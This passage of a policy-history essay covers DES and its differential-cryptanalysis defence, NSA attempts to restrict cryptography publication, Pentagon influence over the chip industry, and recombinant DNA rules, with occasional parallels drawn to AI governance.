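The attacker next needs a table whose outputs differ in a predictable way. For any input difference, a six-bit table has 32 possible pairs of inputs. In a perfectly even table, each of the 16 possible output differences would come from two of those pairs. In the first DES table, the input difference 110100 leads to the output difference 0010 for eight of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who guesses 0010 will be right a quarter of the time.

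But the bets must keep succeeding from round to round, and their probabilities multiply. IBM's rules allowed no bet on a single table better than one in four, and forced most patterns of differences to spread to more tables as they moved through the cipher. The best pattern left to an attacker involves three neighboring tables in every second round, and gets through each time with probability

$$\frac{7}{32} \times \frac{4}{32} \times \frac{5}{32} = \frac{35}{8192}$$

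With some shortcuts at the beginning and end, the pattern has to hold for only about 12 rounds, six of which involve active tables. Since $(35/8192)^6$ is about $2^{-47.2}$, the attacker needs roughly $2^{47}$ chosen plaintexts, messages the attacker picks and gets the victim's machine to encrypt.

That is over 200 times smaller than the $2^{55}$ trials of an average key search, but Coppersmith warned against comparing the two directly. Key search runs on the attacker's own computers, while the differential attack requires the victim to encrypt more than a thousand terabytes of the attacker's material under one key. The attack was therefore never a practical threat to DES.

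The critics of 1976 knew none of this. A Stanford group that included Diffie and Hellman worked out several of IBM's rules by studying the tables, so they could tell that someone had arranged the entries on purpose, but not why. A rule that limits how often one difference produces another defends against the attack, but to anyone who didn't know the attack, it would look like an unexplained regularity in a cipher that an eavesdropping agency had helped to prepare.

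Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, began working on the method in 1988. Their first paper on DES, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, showed how to break versions with up to 15 of the 16 rounds faster than by trying every key. They later extended the attack to all 16. IBM had been about sixteen years ahead of the open literature. Coppersmith had an obvious interest in defending his own design, but readers no longer had to trust him, because anyone could now test the tables against the published method.

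### Help or sabotage

The NSA usually gets the credit. Schneier, in *The Legacy of DES*, writes that academics took two decades to discover that the agency's "tweaks" had improved the cipher, and infers that it was two decades ahead of them in the 1970s. Coppersmith describes the defense as IBM's work and mentions only technical advice from the NSA. According to NIST's retrospective, the agency recommended several changes, including some to the tables. The accounts agree that the tables became stronger, but they don't settle how much of the credit belongs to the NSA.

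The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had investigated the matter while the method was still secret. Its *Unclassified Summary* (1978), four pages drawn from a classified study, concluded that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough and had "indirectly assisted" with the tables, but had not tampered with the design. It also found that IBM had made all the relevant decisions. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years.

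This has held up well for the tables, but it is hard to see how the public could have known that in 1978. The committee had access to secret material and the authority to demand more, but it admitted that it was "in no position to settle scientific arguments" about how long breaking DES would take. There was also no obvious source for a second opinion. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, told the committee that it considered the NSA the government's only competent source of cryptographic expertise. The Bureau of Standards' own project leader for DES had come from the NSA.

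There was good evidence that the agency trusted the cipher. It recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. Boak told an audience cleared for classified information, whom he had no reason to reassure, that the system was very strong and that the agency still saw no way to break it except by trying every key. The agency's director had approved DES for some classified traffic.

Outsiders could not hear that lecture, and Boak explained why the agency would not repeat it to them. Saying that it could not break DES would reveal an upper limit on its abilities to foreign governments, and saying that it could would reveal a lower limit. The NSA would therefore have kept quiet whether it had strengthened the cipher or sabotaged it. Inman did speak in 1979, calling the charge that the agency had weakened DES "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs calls this misleading at best, given the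 negotiation over the key.

I think the suspicion about the tables was wrong and also reasonable.

In secret, the agency had improved or helped to improve one part of the cipher and pushed for a weaker setting in another. Later events made the critics' fear seem more plausible. In 2013 NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had helped to design, after press reports based on leaked documents said the agency had put a back door in it.

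In 1997, NIST began an open competition to replace DES. Fifteen candidates met its initial criteria, and outside cryptographers could attack them all. NIST credits this openness with removing almost all suspicion of trap doors.

### Secrecy orders

During the argument over DES, the NSA was looking for a way to slow the academics down. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), giving only a home address, to warn that papers on cryptography might break the arms export rules. Hellman and two graduate students were due to speak at an IEEE symposium that October. On the advice of Stanford's lawyer, Hellman gave the students' talks for them, since a tenured professor could better survive a long court case. The government did not prosecute anyone.

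The Senate committee found that Meyer had acted alone. According to the NSA's internal history, he did act alone, but the agency was itself considering whether it could use the export rules against publication.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the agency firmer power over patent applications. The Patent Office showed sensitive applications to the defense agencies, and if an agency's head believed that disclosure would harm national security, the Office had to order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Inventors who disobeyed could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. In fiscal year 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 orders. Of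 these orders, 200 covered applications that already carried security markings, so relatively few surprised the inventor.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, was one of those surprised. In April 1978, the same month the Senate committee reported that the government had not harassed researchers, he received an order covering a cipher device. Inman later called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material was already in the open literature. The Patent Office withdrew it in June.

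A group of inventors in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai received a secrecy order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. This order was deliberate. The NSA's reviewers had disagreed about whether the device needed to be secret, and Inman decided that the agency should "err on the side of national security" in cases of doubt. The Patent Office lifted the order in October after protests and press coverage.

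The Act covered only people who applied for patents. Inman acknowledged that the question of an order would not have arisen if Davida had just published in a journal. He wanted something closer to the "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Act, but his proposed bill was "dead on arrival", according to the internal history.

### Voluntary review

The remaining option was persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF funding. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. None had sought a security clearance for the work.

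In 1981, they recommended a trial of voluntary review before publication. Mitchel Wallerstein described the procedure in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), a study for the National Academies. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even then, neither the author nor the journal would have to comply.

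Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. An NSF advisory committee called the plan a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's mission to further basic research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*.

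The fear of compulsion had some basis. In December 1980 the NSF had awarded Adleman a grant on condition that he report any results that might need classifying and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a milder version for Rivest. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA voluntarily, at the same time as it sent them to other researchers for comment.

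By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised security concerns about two and resolved both to the authors' satisfaction. This was a fair number for a field of a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. Mitchel Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would suit other sciences, which were larger and had no single agency with both the expertise and a direct use for the results. The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, since an author could mail it to a journal and to the agency on the same day.

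The voluntary system lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. An informal arrangement among colleagues probably could not have survived the arrival of companies with products to sell, or of researchers abroad who had no obligation to the NSA. The government had more success with export licenses, which limited what companies could sell but did not stop anyone from publishing.

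The damage Inman had feared was slow to arrive because, for years, few customers outside governments wanted strong encryption. By 2014 he was more worried about thefts from poorly protected companies, such as that of design data for the F-35 fighter. He said that if he could make the decision again, he would ask how quickly the academics' systems could be ready for use.

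## Integrated circuits: how military buyers lost the lead

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a complete electronic circuit on one piece of semiconductor. Companies invented the chip, but in the early 1960s the American government bought nearly all the chips they made. By the end of the decade the government was buying less than half of them, and the Pentagon has since tried several ways to regain some of its influence.

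The transistor, the chip's main component, was also a private invention. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, built the first one in December 1947 with its own money. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND paper on the government's role in microelectronics, Bell Labs managers feared that the military would classify the device, so they told the armed forces about it only a week before the public announcement in mid-1948.

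### Two inventors and two large customers

In the 1950s the armed services wanted smaller and more reliable electronics. A 1952 study found that faulty vacuum tubes kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working properly. The Army spent $26 million on a system of tiny modules, the Navy worked on thin-film circuits, and the Air Force paid for a more speculative approach called molecular electronics. The integrated circuit did not fit any of these programs.

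Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working circuit made entirely of semiconductor material in the late summer of 1958. He had no government funding, though he knew of the military's interest. Kilby made his circuits by hand, but Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor saw how to mass-produce integrated circuits with his company's planar process, which builds a device in flat layers and deposits the metal connections on top. Noyce filed for a patent in July 1959. Langlois (2019) argues in *Computers and Semiconductors* that the planar process mattered more than the integrated circuit because the industry's later progress depended on that process.

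Private customers were skeptical. IBM, the largest corporate customer of each major semiconductor firm, decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers. The government took the risk instead. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to design and make circuits. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use them, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile.

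Historians largely agree that these purchases did far more for the industry than government research grants. Mowery reports in *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software* that in 1959 new firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received only 22 percent of federal semiconductor research contracts but made 63 percent of the industry's sales. Most of the research money went to established vacuum tube makers. The prospect of large military orders, which Mowery compares to a prize, led Texas Instruments to spend its own money on meeting military requirements.

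### The government's share of the market

The economist John Tilton published the usual figures for the early market in 1971. Slomovic reproduces them, with the government's share for the first three years partly estimated:

| Year | Government share of US integrated circuit sales | Sales to the government ($ million) | Sales to everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
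| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

Government spending on integrated circuits grew almost 29-fold from 1962 to 1968. The government's share of total spending fell because other customers, who bought almost nothing in 1962, spent $197 million in 1968.

Tilton put the average price of a circuit at $50 in 1962 and $2.33 in 1968. Dividing total sales by price gives roughly 80,000 circuits sold in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. People in the industry expected prices to keep falling. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) projected an average of $1 by 1970.

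The government's share of all semiconductors, including single transistors, peaked at 48 percent in 1960. By 1968 it was 25 percent, compared with 37 percent for integrated circuits alone, so the government was still buying disproportionately from the newest part of the industry. Its share of all semiconductors fell to a low of 6 percent in 1973 and was back up to 12 percent in 1977. Figures for final use show a similar decline. Military and aerospace equipment took half of American semiconductor sales in 1960 and a tenth in 1979. These figures exclude chips that companies such as IBM made for themselves, and including them would lower the military share further. In the 1990s the military bought less than 10 percent of integrated circuits.

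The microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on one chip, shows how far the market had shifted from military to commercial buyers. Intel introduced it in 1971 after Busicom, a Japanese calculator company, ordered a set of chips. The military neither paid for the research nor placed the first order.

### Cost, volume and time

Chip manufacturers get better with practice. They learn to get more working circuits from each wafer, the thin disc of silicon on which they make many chips at once, and they move to larger wafers and smaller components. Tilton estimated that the cost of early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 percent each time a producer's total output to date doubled.

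Suppose the fall is 28 percent, so each doubling leaves 72 percent of the previous cost. A producer that has made $n$ times as many chips as a rival has doubled its output $\log_2 n$ more times, and its relative cost is

$$\frac{C_{\text{large}}}{C_{\text{small}}} = 0.72^{\log_2 n}$$

If $n$ is 64, that is six extra doublings, and $0.72^6 \approx 0.14$, so a chip that costs the small producer $100 costs the large one about $14. At the ends of Tilton's range, it would cost the large producer $26 or $12. For one type of memory chip in the 1970s, the price of storing a bit fell even faster, by 32 percent per doubling.

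The Apollo and Minuteman programs paid for the expensive early production of integrated circuits. That production brought prices down, which attracted commercial customers, who soon outnumbered the military ones.

Even as a small customer, the armed forces could benefit from commercial volume when they bought the same chips as other customers, but they often wanted different ones. Their chips had to withstand wider ranges of temperature and radiation and pass a special reliability program, and the supplier had to keep making the same part for as long as the weapon stayed in service. A firm with calculator and computer makers waiting for its products had little reason to take on that work.

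Weapons also took much longer to develop than chips. Slomovic reports that a new generation of chips appeared every two or three years. If engineers fixed a missile's design in 1970 and the missile entered service in 1978, its electronics would already be about three generations old. According to Mowery, military chips often performed worse than commercial ones by the 1970s, although they could survive more heat and vibration.

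Slomovic adds that officials had become more cautious. In the early 1960s they had bet on untried companies and an untried device, but by the 1980s they saw such bets as a sure way to go over budget and attract bad publicity.

### VHSIC and Sematech

In 1979 the Pentagon began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) program to bring military electronics back to the leading edge. In the Defense Science Board's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) Program*, Norman Augustine, chairman of a Pentagon advisory board, called it one of the department's two or three most important technology programs.

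The program was meant to take six years and cost slightly more than $200 million. It took ten years and cost nearly $900 million, and Mowery says it failed to meet its objectives. Slomovic, writing while it was still running, judged it more favorably. She reports that the contractors achieved the first phase's goal of a fivefold improvement on the best laboratory chips of the day. The two accounts differ mostly in what they count as success. The chips worked, but by 1988 only one weapon, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving circuit boards that used them, because managers of other weapons programs did not want to risk an expensive new part.

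The Pentagon had told bidders that it preferred companies that built military systems, since they were more likely to use the chips, and it encouraged those companies to find chipmakers as partners. It also restricted the use of both the chips and the manufacturing methods, for fear that the Soviet Union would copy them. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices cited possible severe restrictions as a reason for staying out. By 1988 Intel was about to introduce a processor it had developed without VHSIC money, with more than a million transistors and features one micron (a thousandth of a millimeter) wide. VHSIC's first chips had features 1.25 microns wide, though its second phase aimed for half a micron.

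Some manufacturers built separate production lines for the military versions, according to Issues in Science and Technology. This left the armed forces paying high unit prices again. The Defense Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992) wrote that VHSIC had used nearly all of the Pentagon's silicon research money in the 1980s, and that most support for this "essential core technology" stopped when the program ended.

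The Pentagon instead paid to strengthen commercial chipmaking through Sematech, a research consortium that fourteen American companies founded in 1987, when Japanese firms were taking their customers. The companies had more than 80 percent of the country's chipmaking capacity. The government initially provided half of Sematech's $200 million annual budget, out of defense funds. Officials had accepted the argument that the armed forces depended on a healthy civilian chip industry and that military orders alone could no longer sustain it.

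Sematech's members were supposed to share their manufacturing knowledge, but they were competitors and shared less than planned. The consortium had more success helping them work with their equipment suppliers. American chipmakers recovered market share in the early 1990s, but Sematech's contribution is unclear because Japanese manufacturers were declining at the same time and new Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were buying American equipment. Sematech's federal funding had ended by 1997.

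### Perry's order and the Technology Reinvestment Project

In June 1994 Secretary of Defense William Perry ordered the armed services to use commercial standards, or to specify only the performance they needed, wherever practical. Program managers who wanted to apply a detailed military specification had to get a waiver. Congress passed a law the same year to simplify commercial purchases. Perry said of electronics, semiconductors and software that "we do not believe we have to maintain a defense-unique capability".

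A purchase for the 1991 Gulf War had shown what the armed forces could gain by buying commercial products. Military GPS receivers would have cost $34,000 each and taken about 18 months to deliver. Commercial models performed less well in a few respects, but they weighed about a sixth as much, cost $1,300 and were available immediately, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Dual Use Research Project Report* (1996). A panel of retired officers and industry figures produced the report with a grant from the Pentagon's research agency. Where no commercial product met a military need, the panel suggested first trying to change the military concept to fit what was on sale, whereas in the early 1960s chipmakers had fitted their products to the missile.

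The Technology Reinvestment Project, which the Clinton administration launched in 1993, was supposed to get the Pentagon involved earlier, while commercial products were still in development. Companies applied in teams that joined defense firms with commercial ones, or with universities and national laboratories. They had to pay at least half the cost and show that the technology could survive commercially within five years without further federal money. One award funded a turbo alternator for hybrid electric vehicles. It could make tanks harder to detect with infrared sensors and also suited city buses.

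Jay Stowsky, who assessed the project in Issues in Science and Technology, thought it was well designed and almost free of pork-barrel spending. He blamed its short life on politics. President Clinton had described it as "Operation Restore Jobs", although the officials running it never thought of it as a jobs program. It could not quickly replace lost defense jobs, so labor and peace groups lost interest. Business support was also weak, partly because companies had to compete for awards that averaged only about $5.8 million.

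The safeguards against waste also reduced the project's support in Congress, since members could not easily direct awards to their own districts. After the Republican victory in 1994, Congress required that representatives of the armed services hold a majority on the selection panels. It also required a report on each new project's military purpose before any money went out. The Pentagon ended the project in fiscal year 1996 and replaced it with one more closely tied to military needs.

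Stowsky's explanation fits the events well, but better politics might not have solved a second problem. Officials found it easiest to justify an award by showing that industry would not have done the work without it. That favored features that only the military wanted, which had been the mistake in VHSIC. If officials chose work with an obvious commercial future, critics could say that companies would have paid for it anyway, and many recipients admitted that the grant had only sped up their plans.

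### In-Q-Tel and the Defense Innovation Unit

Later efforts were smaller and worked more closely with start-ups. In 1999 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment firm that buys small stakes in young companies whose products might help intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel invested in Keyhole, a maker of mapping software, in 2003. Google bought Keyhole the next year and turned its product into Google Earth. The CIA had found a useful company early, but a small stake gave it little control over who would own the technology.

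Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter, a co-author of *Beyond Spinoff*, opened the Defense Innovation Unit in Silicon Valley in 2015. The unit looks for commercial products that could solve a military problem and pays for prototypes under flexible contracts that avoid most procurement rules. The Technology Reinvestment Project had relied on such contracts, and the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies concluded that the project could not have worked without them.

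The unit was part of a wider attempt, begun in 2014 with a strategy called the Third Offset, to bring the Pentagon and commercial firms closer together. *U.S. Military Innovation In The 21st Century* (2020) examines biometrics and AI and argues that the reforms helped the Pentagon buy and use commercial technology. That is a reasonable test of a purchasing reform, but a customer can become much better at buying without gaining any more say over what companies develop.

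### What a dominant customer could demand

In the early 1960s the government learned about new chips without a special law, because manufacturers hoping for its orders told it what they were working on. The government also told them in detail how their products performed. It often insisted on a second source, another American company able to make an identical part. To win the order, the first company had to give a competitor its design and enough knowledge of its manufacturing process to copy the chip.

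The Air Force's contracts gave it strong powers of access and authority, but those powers extended only as far as its interests as a customer. It wanted chips that worked and arrived on time, and had no particular reason to ask what else people might do with them. If it had supervised the technology on the public's behalf, it would have had the same weakness as the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted its reactors to succeed.

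By the 1980s similar demands drove suppliers away or led them to protect themselves. The Pentagon wanted VHSIC's results to spread among defense contractors but not into commercial products, while the companies that had done the work wanted the opposite. IBM combined its VHSIC technology with its own proprietary technology, which the Pentagon could not force it to share. Intel had enough other customers to refuse to take part. A minor customer that wants to see inside such a company has to offer something the company values or get a law passed.

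### Research money, antitrust and export controls

The state continued to influence the industry after its market share fell. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, credits its chip design program of the late 1970s and 1980s with producing RISC processors, which run a small set of simple instructions very quickly. Descendants of these designs run most of the world's mobile phones. The claim about the program comes from DARPA's own anniversary publication, and IBM had built an early RISC machine with its own money. But DARPA paid for the work at Berkeley and Stanford that made the approach widely known, when the military bought only a small fraction of the chips sold.

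Antitrust law had been at least as important. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949, and the 1956 settlement led the company to license its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates. In return AT&T sought access to other firms' patents, and Mowery writes that cross-licenses with AT&T came to link all the patents in the industry. The threat of the lawsuit had probably encouraged AT&T to share its knowledge even earlier, though Langlois thinks the company also expected to benefit from other firms' improvements.

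Export controls likewise give the government considerable power over the chip industry, even though the Pentagon is a very small customer. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. But officials had to base the rule on measurable properties of chips, including how fast they exchange data with one another, and the companies knew better than anyone how to design around it. Within weeks the American chip designer Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, below the rule's limit of 600. The Commerce Department did not change the rule until October 2023.

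## Recombinant DNA: open science, and companies outside the rules

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Bacteria that receive this DNA copy it each time they divide and may start making the protein that a foreign gene encodes, such as human insulin. The technique began in university laboratories, where researchers often discussed their experiments before doing them.

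In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, described her planned experiment to a summer class at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. She wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the class, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people, and he contacted Berg to insist that the experiment stop. Mertz dropped it, according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). Pollack had no authority over a laboratory at Stanford, but he learned of the hazard before the bacteria had been made.

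### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) showed that bacteria would copy spliced DNA. With John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they soon did the same with frog DNA. They published their methods, so other laboratories could follow within months. The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a panel on the dangers. In an open letter in July 1974, the panel asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria.

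The biologists stopped the experiments and published their reasons, whereas American physicists in 1940 had continued their fission work but stopped publishing it. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause probably held partly because few laboratories could do the work yet and because the letter promised a conference to decide what came next.

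About 150 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described four levels:

| Risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
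|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
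| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste |

The participants ruled out some experiments for the time being, including cloning toxin genes and growing more than 10 liters of bacteria that could make a harmful product. They admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and warned that serious problems might arise later, when industry used the methods on a large scale.

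### Rules attached to grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976. They turned the Asilomar levels into four grades of laboratory, P1 to P4, and required each institution to have a biosafety committee. A national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, at first made up almost entirely of scientists, advised the NIH director.

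Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, stresses in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that these were guidelines, not regulations. NIH could attach conditions to its grants without a new law, and it could punish a breach by suspending money for one project or for every project at the institution. This gave it strong leverage over universities, but a company without a grant had no NIH money to lose. Other federal agencies agreed to apply the same rules to the research they funded, although the Defense Department at first reserved the right to depart from them for national security reasons.

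Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded Genentech two months before the guidelines came out. The company's early insulin work took place in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF, where the guidelines did apply. Cloning the natural human insulin gene would have required a P4 laboratory, so Boyer hired chemists at the City of Hope hospital to build the gene artificially. Their version had no unknown stretches of human or viral DNA, which the strictest rules were meant to contain. A rival, Walter Gilbert of Harvard, took his experiments to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British biological warfare center. Another group at UCSF cloned rat insulin genes with a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The group kept working with the clones for about a month after discovering the breach, then destroyed them.

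The federal rules therefore shaped the race to produce insulin while the work was done at universities. Once Genentech had its own building in South San Francisco, the company could choose whether to follow them.

Patent licensing offered another way to get companies to follow the NIH guidelines. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the call for a pause, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Cohen later said that Stanford would require industrial licensees to follow the guidelines. But Stanford's licensing manager had conceded that patents were not the main safeguard against misuse, and the Patent Office did not issue the patent until December 1980.

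A federal law would have covered everyone, but Congress did not pass one. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that no existing statute clearly reached all recombinant DNA research, and members of Congress introduced twelve bills over the next two years. Scientists lobbied hard against them. Two major bills got through committee, but none reached a vote in either chamber (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). In 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed only that companies and others outside the guidelines notify the government of their work, and Congress did not act on that either.

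### What companies submitted

The advisory committee began reviewing company plans in September 1979, and NIH adopted a formal voluntary scheme the following January. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, a 1981 report to Congress, describes how it worked. A company set up a biosafety committee like a university's and registered its projects with NIH. It had to ask the NIH director for approval before growing more than 10 liters of engineered bacteria, and again before each increase in scale. Its application described the DNA so that the advisory committee could judge whether the company understood the DNA well enough and had shown that it contained no harmful sequences. At first the company also had to describe its laboratory practices and containment equipment, but from September 1980 it only had to name the containment level it would use.

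Companies feared for their trade secrets because anyone may request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts commercial secrets, but Whale (1977), in *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute*, argued that a law without its own guarantee of confidentiality would essentially destroy the prospect of patents. Under the voluntary scheme, a company could first show its papers to the health department's information officer, who gave an informal opinion on whether the public could obtain them. If the officer thought the public could, the company got the papers back. NIH consulted the applicant about the wording of any public notice, and the advisory committee discussed the application in closed session.

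In May 1979 the committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, for compulsory compliance, but Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, went ahead with the voluntary plan. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee was giving its approval without any authority to act. The same objection applies to voluntary federal testing of AI models.

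Some members refused to attend the closed sessions. Others worried that they did not understand the industrial processes they were judging. The committee had no fermentation expert until January 1981, sixteen months after it began reviewing company plans. It once turned down an application after a member who knew the donor species pointed out that the species could make a potent nerve poison, which the applicant had not mentioned. With fewer members present, the committee was less likely to catch such an omission in a company's plans.

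NIH could not penalize a company that ignored its advice, and from September 1980 it relied on the company's own biosafety committee to check the factory. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies were breaking the rules, but there was so little monitoring that violations were unlikely to be found. Companies had reasons to comply. In a negligence suit, a court would probably have judged their conduct against the guidelines, and drug makers already took similar precautions to keep their products pure. Companies also wanted to avoid legislation, but the Office worried that newer firms, which had not faced the bills of 1977, might be more willing to take shortcuts.

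The argument over closed sessions continued when the company Advanced Genetic Sciences proposed a field test of bacteria meant to protect plants from frost. NIH announced a closed session, then opened as much of it as possible at the request of several members, according to *NIH Settlement* (1984). The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued anyway, arguing that NIH lacked sufficient grounds to close any part of the discussion.

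### The Cambridge ordinance

Massachusetts cities had long held the power to stop activities that might injure public health, whoever funded them. In early 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. It advertised the required public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper without mentioning recombinant DNA, as Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. In June, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with Harvard for years, learned about the plan from an article in an alternative weekly.

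After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. It then agreed unanimously that the research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

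The council passed the resulting ordinance 9–0 on February 7, 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to "all recombinant DNA experiments in the City of Cambridge", so it covered companies as well as universities. A city committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility. The ordinance banned the most hazardous class of work.

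The Cambridge board suggests that lay people can learn enough to be useful if they have the time and can question experts who disagree, although Vannevar Bush had thought that a small-town lawyer in Congress could not assess an atomic bomb. The board added specific requirements for laboratories, such as testing their new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and, as far as the technology allowed, checking whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines.

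Enforcement of the ordinance was weaker than its text. In 1980 Biogen became the first biotechnology company to choose a site in Cambridge, and its inquiry revealed that the city had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978. The city committee had also lost so many members that it could no longer function. Local rules had limited reach in any case, since Harvard biologists could and did take their experiments to laboratories elsewhere.

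Biogen nevertheless helped the city write new rules. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and it preferred a city that had already debated recombinant DNA to neighboring ones where a debate could start at any time. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to an annual public review of its permit, which could have shut a plant that had cost millions of dollars. The council settled on an annual inspection and passed the revised ordinance 8–1 in April 1981. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* quotes Councilor Sandra Graham as saying that the country could not "leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves".

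Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried neighboring Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents turned out to question its plans, the aldermen refused it a permit, and it eventually settled in Cambridge. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA. Scheffler argues that companies and their lenders came to value the rules because a permit reduced the risk of a public revolt after they had built a laboratory. But Cambridge had unusual bargaining power because companies wanted to be near its universities. American states that pass laws on AI companies are also filling a gap left by Congress, but they may not all have that bargaining power.

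### How the rules loosened

Within six months of issuing the guidelines, NIH was already considering how to revise them. Fredrickson concedes that the molecular biologists who wrote them should have consulted experts on infection, who thought it unlikely that *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, could become an epidemic germ. Government scientists tested the danger by putting DNA from a mouse tumor virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The viral DNA was far less infectious in the bacteria than in the virus itself. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium would seldom make a working protein from a natural animal gene.

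Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979 and exempted many experiments. A year later NIH relaxed the rules for much of the work with K-12, which laboratories used in about 80 percent of studies. In spring 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that researchers could do 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest level of containment, and that 97 percent needed no federal registration or review. That July, NIH exempted K-12 research completely.

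David Baltimore of MIT, who had helped call for the 1974 pause, proposed in 1981 that the guidelines become a voluntary code without penalties. In February 1982 the advisory committee instead voted 17–3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

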